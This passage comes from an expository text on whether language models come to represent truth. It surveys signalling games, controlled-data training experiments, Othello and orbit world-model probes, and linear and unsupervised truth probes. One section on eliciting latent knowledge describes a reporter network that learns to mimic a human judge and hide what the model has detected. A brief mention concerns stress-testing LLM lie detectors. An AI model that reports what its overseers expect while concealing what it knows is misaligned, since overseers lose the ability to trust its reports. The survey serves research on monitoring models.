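The main assumption here is that a listener learns nothing from hearing what she already knows, so speakers have little reason to repeat it. But speakers often repeat themselves deliberately, in case a listener misheard or misunderstood. The test also relies on the probability of saying the same sentence twice, which rarely happens. A model can estimate that probability badly with almost no effect on its average loss, so training does little to correct the error. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test by counting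 sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text to test four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 learned from, and about 10¹⁷ to test ten-word sentences. In a simulated language with seven utterances and three possible worlds, they recovered entailments better than chance from a model that predicted each word from the two before it.

The theorem requires speakers to be sincere but not correct. If everyone sincerely believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the ideal model would still show that "Sydney is the capital" entails "Australia has a capital", but it could not show that the first sentence was false. The proof thus supports what Coelho Mollo and Millière call relational grounding, a connection between words and other words, but does not settle questions about reference or truth.

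### Signals that start without a meaning

The words in a training text already have meanings when training starts. We can examine whether feedback could create meaning by using a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who cannot see the state and must choose an act. Both win if the act suits the state. The signals initially mean nothing, and the players cannot agree on a code beforehand.

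In *Learning to signal* (2009), Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed players who learn by a simple rule. Suppose the sender sees whether it is raining or sunny, and the receiver has to bring an umbrella for rain or a hat for sun. The sender has an urn for each kind of weather, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, each starting with one ball marked "umbrella" and one marked "hat". Each player chooses by drawing a ball from the relevant urn and putting it back. If the receiver brings the right item, each player adds another ball like the one drawn to the same urn. Otherwise, nothing changes.

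| Round | Weather | Signal | Receiver brings | Balls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | A | Umbrella | An A to the rain urn, an "umbrella" to the A urn |
| 2 | Sun | A | Umbrella | None |
| 3 | Sun | B | Hat | A B to the sun urn, a "hat" to the B urn |

Before the first round, the chance of winning is 1/2. After the third, the sender has a 2/3 chance of signalling rain with A, and the receiver has a 2/3 chance of responding to A with an umbrella, so on a rainy day they win this way with probability 4/9. They can also win if the sender draws B and the receiver draws "umbrella", which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Their total chance of winning on a rainy day is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, and it is the same on a sunny day.

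Argiento and colleagues prove that if the two states are equally likely and independent from round to round, the fraction of rounds that the players win tends to 1 with probability 1. The players end up using A for rain and B for sun half the time, and the reverse code the other half. The proof follows the quantity

Q = (rain-A × sun-B) − (rain-B × sun-A)

where each term is that type's share of all the sender's balls. Q is 0 when the signals carry no information about the weather. In the example it is 0 at the start and 1/12 after the third round, and it can reach at most 1/4, when the code is perfect. Whenever Q is above or below 0, its expected change is in the same direction, so a chance association between a signal and a state tends to grow. The hardest part of the proof is to show that the players cannot get stuck near 0.

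The guarantee depends on having two equally likely states. Suppose it rains on 90 percent of days. If the receiver always brings an umbrella, the players will win 90 percent of the time whatever the sender does, and they may never develop a useful signal. Argiento and colleagues saw this happen in simulations but didn't prove that it occurs. Jeffrey Barrett's *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006) also found that unequal probabilities made such failures more likely, and that learning rules that punished mistakes could make them less likely.

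With more than two states, learning can go wrong even when the states are equally likely. Suppose there are three signals and three states: rain, sun and snow. The sender might use A for both rain and sun, and B and C interchangeably for snow. The receiver is then always right about snow but can only guess after hearing A, so the players win two thirds of the time. If the sender tries B on a sunny day, the receiver will guess snow, and because the players lose, neither will add a ball.

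Argiento and colleagues had left open whether learning could settle into such a code. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that it does so with positive probability. They also proved that the chance of winning rises on average and converges to some value, so the players improve even when they never reach a perfect code. According to *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis Skyrms signaling games* (2021), about 9 percent of simulated games fail to reach a perfect code with three states, 21 percent with four and 59 percent with eight.

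When the players succeed, we can read A equally well as "it is raining" or as "bring an umbrella", because each state in the game has exactly one suitable act. The first reading is natural, and Millikan's theory would support it because the receiver's success depends on the rain. The second is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false.

The game also assumes that the players win only if the act suits the actual weather. If an umpire who always mistakes fog for rain decided whether they had won, they would develop a code that fits his mistakes. A verifier reward resembles the original game when its tests check what the engineers care about, while preference training is closer to the game with the umpire. Language models also start with words that people have already given meanings, so the theorem describes how feedback could create a signal's meaning, not how these models learn their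 vocabulary.

### Whether usefulness favours accuracy

Animals benefit from getting food and avoiding being eaten, but are rarely rewarded for accurate perception itself. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), Prakash, Stephens, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues argue that natural selection does not favour accurate perception, even though one might expect it to help with both. They assume that perception involves inferring states of the world, and compare two strategies. One estimates the true state and acts on that estimate. The other chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff without estimating the state. They prove that the second strategy consistently does better.

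Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle that is the wind with probability 0.7 and a fox with probability 0.3. Staying to feed is worth 1 if it is the wind and −10 if it is a fox, while running away is worth 0. A rabbit using the truth strategy acts on the most probable state, the wind, so it stays, for an expected payoff of 0.7 − 3 = −2.3. A rabbit using the fitness strategy runs away and gets 0.

The comparison is rather weak, because a third rabbit could represent both probabilities correctly, multiply them by the payoffs, and run away too. It would do as well as the second rabbit and represent the situation more accurately than the first. So the comparison shows the harm of ignoring uncertainty more than any harm from accuracy. The Brier score would also penalise the first rabbit for rounding 0.7 up to 1.

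The case against accuracy is stronger when an animal can have only a few perceptions. Suppose the salt in a pond has four equally likely levels. The middle two are worth 10 to an animal that drinks there, and the lowest and highest are worth 0. The animal can have just two perceptions, and it has to choose between two ponds. If it perceives ponds as "less salty" (the lower two levels) or "more salty" (the upper two), ponds of either kind are worth 5 on average, so perceiving them doesn't help it choose. If one perception covers the middle levels and the other covers the extremes, it will find a good pond whenever there is one. That happens three times in four, so it gets 7.5 on average.

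The second way of perceiving isn't obviously false, although it does not preserve the order of the salt levels, which is the sort of failure that Hoffman and his colleagues emphasise. The first perception occurs when the salt level really is moderate. On Millikan's theory, it would represent something like drinkable water and would be false of a pond that was too salty. The example therefore shows that selection for usefulness determines which facts an animal perceives, not that its perceptions are wrong.

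The philosopher Manolo Martínez replied to Hoffman in 2019 with a family of counterexamples in which usefulness does drive representations towards objective facts. He argued that Hoffman's sceptical conclusion holds only for animals that rely on simple cues, and fails when an animal must combine separate pieces of information to find out what is useful.

For example, suppose summer and winter are equally likely, and a fruit is equally likely to be red or green in either season. Red fruit is edible only in summer, and green fruit only in winter. Half the fruit of each colour is then edible, so a visual state that responds to red carries full information about a fruit's colour but none about whether it is edible. An animal that combines this state with another that tracks the season can pick edible fruit every time. Selection for usefulness would preserve the visual state because it tracked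 colour, an objective fact, rather than payoff.

The two sides are therefore partly describing different situations. Feedback on usefulness can shape a state that serves one fixed purpose to fit that purpose and nothing else. But when many purposes draw on the same fact in different ways, a state that tracks the fact itself is often the most efficient solution, though neither side's argument proves that learning will find it.

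Networks can be in either situation. The wolf classifier was trained for one task on 20 photographs, and a state that tracked snow was as useful as one that tracked wolves. A language model may need the location of Lisbon to predict flight times, time zones and directions, so it may be useful for the model to represent the location separately from any one of these uses. But in each case the representation is useful because it helps the model predict text correctly, so the most useful state would include any mistake about Lisbon that the texts shared.

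## Experiments that train models on controlled data

In ordinary text, true statements are often more common than false ones and appear in better-written sources. If a language model prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" as Australia's capital, it is hard to tell whether the truth of the answer, its frequency or its usual style explains the preference. Researchers can separate these explanations by writing the training data and training a model on it from scratch. For example, they can make a true answer and a false one equally common and identical in format, then check whether the model still favours the true one.

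### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on 5,000 computer-generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the errors were random, so a solution that should end in 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11. In another, one false rule produced every error of a given type, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

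Earlier studies of contradictory data usually tested a model by comparing two answers, the correct one and a single wrong one. This test is biased whenever a problem can go wrong in several ways. Suppose there are 12 possible errors, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among the errors, about 0.04 each. The correct solution then beats any single error easily, although the model has no preference for correct solutions as a group. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every error that the program could have produced:

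share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, however many errors are possible.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
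| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, only the largest of these models favoured the correct solutions. The smaller models' low scores don't show that they favoured the errors, because small models spread some probability over strings that never occurred in training, and the measure counts all of it against the correct answer. Even when Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no false solutions, the smallest scored only 64.1 percent, while the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7 percent.

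On the pairwise test, the 86-million-parameter model found the correct solution more probable, per character, than the one wrong solution in the training text in 87.4 percent of problems. That is 37.4 points above chance, about four times the 9 points on the fuller measure. The smaller models show no preference on the fuller measure but still score between 72 and 89 percent on the pairwise test.

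A model that minimised its cross-entropy perfectly on this text would give the correct solutions a probability of exactly 50 percent, so even the 9 extra points are a little surprising. Because the loss does not reward correctness, they must come from how these networks generalise when they fall short of that minimum. One plausible reason is that a network can work out the correct answer from the problem but can only guess or memorise a random error.

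A consistent false rule removes this advantage, since a network can compute the rule's answers just as well as the correct ones. The correct solutions then got slightly less than half of the probability at every size. Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall to length, because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. Among problems whose two solutions had the same length, the correct solutions got between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

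When the false rule was also more common than the true one, the smallest model preferred the false solution in most pairs. It did so in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the training solutions were false, and in 90 percent when 80 percent were. The pairwise test is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong answer to each problem. Krestnikov found something similar in ordinary prose, with models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs. Half the paragraphs were unaltered, and half had names swapped by a fixed scheme that turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models preferred the original to the altered version between 46 and 49 percent of the time.

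### When a model can predict the error

Krestnikov first thought that compression explained the results. The rules of algebra are shorter than a list of random errors, so a network that learns the most compact description of its data should favour the correct solutions more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated. Two experiments seemed to confirm this, but they no longer did when he applied the fuller measure.

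The first experiment replaced the single false rule with several and picked one at random to produce each error. With two false rules instead of one, the pairwise score rose from 47 to 79 percent, but the correct solutions' share of probability hardly changed, going from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The second experiment used a single rule that added a number from a stored table to a product, and varied the table from 1 entry to 64. As the table grew, the correct solution's score against the particular error in the text rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent, but its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. In both experiments, the score against a particular error rose because the model spread its probability over more wrong answers.

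Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models favour the truth more strongly as falsehoods get harder to describe. He withdrew two other claims from the first version of the paper: that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the preference for correct answers appears at every model size.

A third experiment keeps the list of possible errors the same and changes only how the training text picks one from it. In the easiest version to learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determines the error. Here are the results for a model with 474 million parameters, on problems it had not seen in training:

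| How the text picks the false answer | Correct share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% |

When the model could learn which error to expect, the correct answer's share fell from about 5 points above chance to about 7 points below it. The pattern held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, though most of the larger models had only two training runs each.

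The data don't establish that the model had come to prefer the false system. The correct answer still had 65.1 percent of the probability when compared only with the error that the rule selects. Its share of the whole list fell below half only because the model also gave some probability to the other errors, which might mean that it was less sure of its arithmetic. The two training texts also contained different problems, so one may have taught arithmetic better than the other.

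The study is a single-author preprint, and its main positive result is modest, though Krestnikov obtained almost the same figure, 59.4 percent, on a second set of problems that another program wrote. The result about consistent errors also has an unexplained exception. The table with one entry is a single false rule, yet the correct answers beat it at every model size. So consistency does not always protect a false rule, but it did in most of these tests, as it would for an annotator who labelled every wolf a dog.

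### A truth direction that lowers the loss

In Krestnikov's experiments, the surrounding text gave no clue whether a correct or an incorrect solution would follow. Real documents often contain such clues, and a model can lower its loss by using them, as in the example of web pages and neurology textbooks. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked whether this reduction in loss was enough to make a network represent the difference between true and false statements, without stylistic cues.

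The training data consists of pairs of statements. A true pair might be "The capital of France: Paris. Churchill's nationality: British." In a false pair, random answers replace both correct ones. Each pair is true with probability ρ. Because the statements in a pair are either both true or both false, a model that detects a mistake in the first can predict one in the second.

Suppose 99 percent of pairs are true. A model that ignores the first statement should give the usual answer to the second a probability of about 0.99 and leave 0.01 for all the others. On a false pair, its loss is about −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits, higher than if it knew the pair was false. On a true pair, its loss is only 0.01 bits higher than if it knew the pair was true. Knowing whether each pair is true therefore reduces the average loss by about 0.08 bits per pair. With many possible answers, the reduction for any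 share of true pairs is Shannon's entropy for the choice between true and false, which is largest, at 1 bit, when half of the pairs are true, and zero when all of them are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network most language models use, on data in which 99 percent of the pairs were true. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but at that stage it gave the usual answer a probability close to 1 even after a false statement. Its internal states for true and false pairs separated along a line only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At about the same time, it began to give the usual answer a lower probability after a false statement.

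A fairly simple circuit does this. When the network processes "The capital of France: Paris", it retrieves the answer it has memorised and, in effect, subtracts the answer in the text. The two largely cancel if they match, but otherwise leave a remainder in the vector of numbers that the network uses for its next prediction. The network then rescales this vector to a fixed length, a standard step called normalisation.

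Suppose, for illustration, that the part of the vector supporting "British" has length 3 and a mismatch adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The whole vector then has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 reduces the support for "British" to 0.6. Without a mismatch, the whole vector has length 3, and rescaling makes the support 1. Rescaling therefore makes the network more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

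Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the network's weights have this pattern, a flat boundary separates its states for true and false statements after normalisation, but not without it. They also prove that three large steps of gradient descent are enough to produce the main parts of the pattern in a simplified network. In that network, the pattern appears even if all the training pairs are true. But in the experiments where the network could adjust all its weights, a truth direction emerged only when some pairs were false, and one false pair in a thousand was enough.

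The same order of learning appeared when the researchers trained small transformers on sentences about real people and places. They then looked for the effect in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct answer to the next one was about 4.6 times lower than after true sentences. The researchers partly reversed this drop by taking the average difference between the model's activations (its internal numbers) for true and false statements and adding it to the activations. This fits their account, but they say it does not show that a large model uses the same circuit. A model might also copy the pattern of wrong answers in its prompt for other reasons.

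The account also requires false statements to occur together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this using labels for about 71,000 mentions of events in news articles. Two mentions from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weaker support than it seems, because labels of this kind record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike was called off could contain several mentions labelled "certainly false" without saying anything false.

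The paper acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that the "true" answer in the training data is the one that usually follows a given subject, and random replacements are rare. If most of the text had named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the same process would presumably have put "Sydney" on the true side of the boundary. The experiment shows that learning from prediction error on text can create an internal signal for whether a statement fits what the network has memorised, and that later predictions depend on that signal. Because the true answer is always the most frequent one in the data, the experiment cannot show that the signal tracks truth rather than frequency.

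### An Othello board inside a network

Other experiments test whether a network trained to predict sequences represents the situation that produces them. Coelho Mollo and Millière relied on one of these, Othello-GPT, when they suggested that prediction alone might give a model states about a world. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million random games, given only as lists of moves such as "C5". The network received no board or rules, and the 60 possible moves were at first unrelated symbols.

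Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move in games of Othello. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, trained a new network only on games that began with the other three, and tested it on games that began with the excluded move. Its error rate was 0.02 percent.

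They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The best probe identified whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26 percent of the time. Simple linear probes had error rates above 20 percent on this task, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a later finding that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, and that a linear probe can easily detect this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other language models on the game and also found the board layout in them.

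A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, leaving the list of moves as it was. If the network uses this information, its predictions should then fit the altered board. Its predictions differed from the legal moves on that board by an average of 2.68 squares before the change and 0.12 after. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach, where the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network can't have been recalling boards from similar games.

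Defenders of structural correspondence need this kind of evidence because it shows that the network's predictions depend on the correspondence. It also rebuts the strongest form of the claim that prediction can teach a network only which symbols tend to follow which.

### A robot that the text never shows

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran a similar experiment with computer programs that use commands such as "move" and "turnRight" to move a robot around a grid. Each training example gave five starting grids, the five grids the program produced from them, and then the program itself. The text never showed where the robot was between the first command and the last.

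The network had 350 million parameters, and by the end of training it wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new examples. For the first half of training it produced repetitive programs, and only about 10 percent of them were correct. In the third quarter it learned what programs typically look like, but its accuracy rose only to 25 percent. Almost all of the remaining improvement came in the last quarter. Over the second half of training, probes also became better at reading the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle, and this improvement closely followed the rise in accuracy.

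But the network might have stored only the list of commands, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from it. Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the commands different meanings, such as making "turnRight" mean "move". They calculated where the robot would have gone under the new meanings and trained new probes to read this from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been about as easy to read as the old ones. One type of probe scored 79 percent with the original meanings and 67 percent with the new ones. It scored 77 percent when the only change was to swap left and right.

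The gap is evidence that the network represents something about what the commands do. But 67 percent is still fairly high, so probes can evidently recover a lot on their own, and their raw accuracy is a poor guide to what a network represents.

Bender and Koller had conceded that a system could learn what programs mean from programs paired with tests, if its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. The developers in this experiment did not do that, and the starting and final grids were only more text for the model to predict. But every program in the training text correctly turned the starting grids that came before it into the final grids. The grids therefore worked like the programmers' assertions in the proofs about learning meaning from text, and all of them were guaranteed to be true.

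### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can predict well without forming the representation a researcher expects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which planets moved according to Newton's laws. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly in systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all of the variation.

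Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to output this force, on the assumption that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics would pick it up quickly. It did poorly. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not mention distance at all. When they applied the same search to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered the correct law every time.

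The same researchers also trained a model on lists of Othello moves, then trained it again on many small, invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. If the model relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two different games that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, while one without the earlier Othello training scored 0.71. A model trained to output the board itself often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one.

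This is compatible with the earlier Othello result, because the two experiments test different things. Li and colleagues showed that information about the board controls the network's next move. Vafa and colleagues showed that such models don't readily use the board for other purposes, and that they may keep only the parts that affect the next move. This is roughly what we should expect, because the error signal penalises a model for confusing two boards only if the confusion changes its predictions.

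The result about orbits depends more on the details of training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so neighbouring bins were as unrelated at the start as any two words. The network had learned the order of the bins only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate distances and therefore forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added some noise to make the model more robust, and varied how many past positions it could see.

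When the network was given 100 past positions, researchers could read the size and shape of a planet's elliptical orbit from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, they could read the forces better than the orbit, with an R² of about 0.999 for the forces. Both papers compare the network given 100 positions to Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses, and the network given two to Newton, who explained why.

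The same kind of error signal led to two different representations, depending on how far back the network could look. This qualifies Rothschild's remark that general-purpose networks need special scaffolding to recover Newton's laws, since the scaffolding here was little more than a short memory. The network that represented ellipses made more accurate predictions, so the deeper explanation did not come with lower error. But the ellipse network had not learned anything false, because a single planet circling a fixed sun does move in an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian network would cope with a situation unlike any in its training data.

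### Worlds with nothing outside the record

Li and colleagues' experiment used no physical Othello boards, so each position was whatever the list of moves implied. The transcript therefore couldn't be wrong about the game in the way that a news report can be wrong about a strike. A network that represents what the transcript describes would also represent what is true, and no test within the game can distinguish the two. The experiments with the robot's grids and the simulated planets have the same limitation. All these experiments support the argument that prediction can produce states that represent the situation a text describes, like the room in the story about the key, but they don't show what a network does when the description is wrong.

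Krestnikov's data contains wrong answers to algebra problems, but a network can check those using only the problem itself. It cannot work out the capital of Australia from the question alone. If equally many sentences named Canberra and Sydney as the capital, the network could favour the true answer only by drawing on other text, such as an account of where the Australian parliament sits.

Closed worlds may also make falsehood look more robust than it is, because a false rule in them seldom conflicts with anything else. In the real world, someone who consistently expanded a(b + c) as ab + c would order the wrong number of tiles for a floor. Krestnikov added such conflicts by including steps that checked a false rule's result against another kind of problem. The smallest model then preferred the correct solution in 71 percent of pairs, compared with 47 percent without the checks, and the 86-million-parameter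 model did so in about 60 percent, compared with 51. But he measured this only with the pairwise test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is real.

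## Searching trained language models for a representation of truth

Researchers who write a model's training data know how often each answer occurs in it, but they don't have that control over a large language model already trained on much of the internet. Anyone with a copy of such a model can, however, read every number it computes while processing a sentence. Since about 2022, researchers have searched these numbers, called activations, for something that differs between true and false statements. A quantity that tracked the truth even when the most common answer is false would be good evidence that learning from error can produce a state that tracks truth.

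### How to train and test a probe

Most of these searches use a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and label each one true or false. They give the statements to the model one at a time and record the activations in one layer at the final full stop, where the network can draw on the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model that Poulis and colleagues studied, this gives a list h of 4,096 numbers for each statement. After subtracting the average list, they fit 4,096 weights w so that

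p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and w is the truth direction. The model itself does not change.

Like the wolf classifier, the probe learns from labels, so it will use anything that separates the labelled examples, whether or not that is truth. Researchers therefore test it on other kinds of statement. They often measure its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

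In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to tell true sentences from false ones, and reached high accuracy on their own datasets. Those datasets contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negations like "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that when they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even if the classifiers had trained on other negated sentences.

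To see how a probe can fail like this, suppose only two activations matter. One depends on whether the statement is true, and the other on whether the city is in the country, whatever the statement says. Researchers build a probe by subtracting the average activations for false affirmative statements from the average for true ones, which gives weights of 2 and 6.

| Statement | Truth | City and country match | Score |
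|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +3 | 20 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −3 | −20 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −3 | −16 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +3 | 16 |

The probe gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated ones wrong. If truth had a value of 3 and the match a value of 1, the weights would be 6 and 2, and the probe would get all four right.

Poulis and colleagues found that, within a single model, a truth probe could fail on negated statements at one depth and work well on them at another. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and a direction that does not reverse explained about 10 percent. At layer 12,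 each explained about a third. In the middle layers, the direction that does not reverse was dominant, and the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements. Failure on negated statements therefore does not show that a model lacks a representation of truth, since the researchers may have probed too early a layer.

### What the labels cannot separate

Negation is fairly easy to test because anyone can add "not" to a sentence. But a probe could also respond to the topic, the wording, how probable the text is, or how many people believe the claim.

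In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tried to control for topic and wording by training probes on simple statements about one subject and testing them on another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares some of their results with those of a classifier that uses only the words of each statement, not the model's activations. After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, this classifier had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish translations, no better than chance. The probes for two Llama-2 models scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test, so they must have used something besides the wording.

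Another pair of datasets gave a much worse result. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the word-only classifier scored 0.00 on statements that one number is smaller than another. A classifier that looks only at the numbers should fail this way, because any two different numbers that make "larger" true make "smaller" false. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55. The smaller model's probe seems to have picked up mainly the order of the numbers.

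Truth is harder to separate from probability, because models usually assign higher probability to true sentences than to false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reversed this relation by showing models a series of questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made another wrong answer more probable. A probe for truth should still score the right answer higher, while a probe for probability should score the wrong one higher.

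Common opinion is even harder to rule out. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers need well-settled claims for training and testing, and such claims are usually ones that most Westerners believe and anyone can check online. A probe for "true and easy to verify online" would get the same scores as a probe for truth, and the two might give different answers only on questions where nobody has a reliable label.

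The extreme case is a probe that predicts what a human judge would say. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a model runs a museum's security system, and engineers train a second network, a reporter, to use the model's activations to answer questions. A guard who watches the cameras supplies the training labels. Then a thief replaces a painting with a good copy, and the model detects the theft through a weight sensor that the guard cannot see. A reporter that has learned to report what the model has detected will answer that the painting is gone, while one that has learned to simulate the guard will answer that it is still there.

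Both reporters give the same answer on every night when the guard is right, so we cannot tell from those nights which one training has produced. If the training data include the night of the theft, training will favour the reporter that simulates the guard, because his label for that night is wrong. Adding more examples labelled by the same guard would not help.

### A method without labels

A possible way round the judge is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a quantity that obeys the logic of truth, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the activations for each version and subtracted the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, so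 that the probe could not simply read the last word. They then trained a probe that gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability p⁻. For each question, the loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the lower of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Probabilities of 1 and 0, which are both consistent and confident, give a loss of zero.

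But 0 and 1 also give zero loss, so a probe that got every question backwards would have as low a loss as one that got every question right. For simplicity, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading of the probe's output gave the higher accuracy, which requires some labels. They also described a way to choose that, in principle, needs no labels.

The method's accuracy averaged 71.2 percent across five models and ten datasets, which covered topics such as film reviews, news and common sense. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards certain answers, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7 percent. When prompts began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. So the model's activations still contained the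 right answers when the bad examples made its output less accurate.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss without detecting knowledge. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Such a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The loss is then [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0 for an even number and [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0² = 0 for an odd number.

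Farquhar and colleagues also proved, using a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same loss as the original. These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that they can be linear. Truth might still be the most prominent feature that fits the loss, so they also ran experiments.

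Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two simpler methods that don't use labels also learned the random words. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, which would require no representation of Alice.

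In a third experiment, the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the question the probe had to answer. Its examples showed Alice classifying texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. Among probes that differed only in their random starting weights, almost half gave Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies, and the rest gave the right one. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer, so this result was less general.

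A person's opinions can be consistent in the required way, although Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features besides truth would be. Representing the opinions of many people and groups would also help a model predict text from the internet. Adding more rules of logic to the loss would exclude features that track random words, but not a well-reasoned set of false beliefs. A probe trained with labels did well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, but someone has to judge what is true to supply the labels.

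### Four standards for a belief

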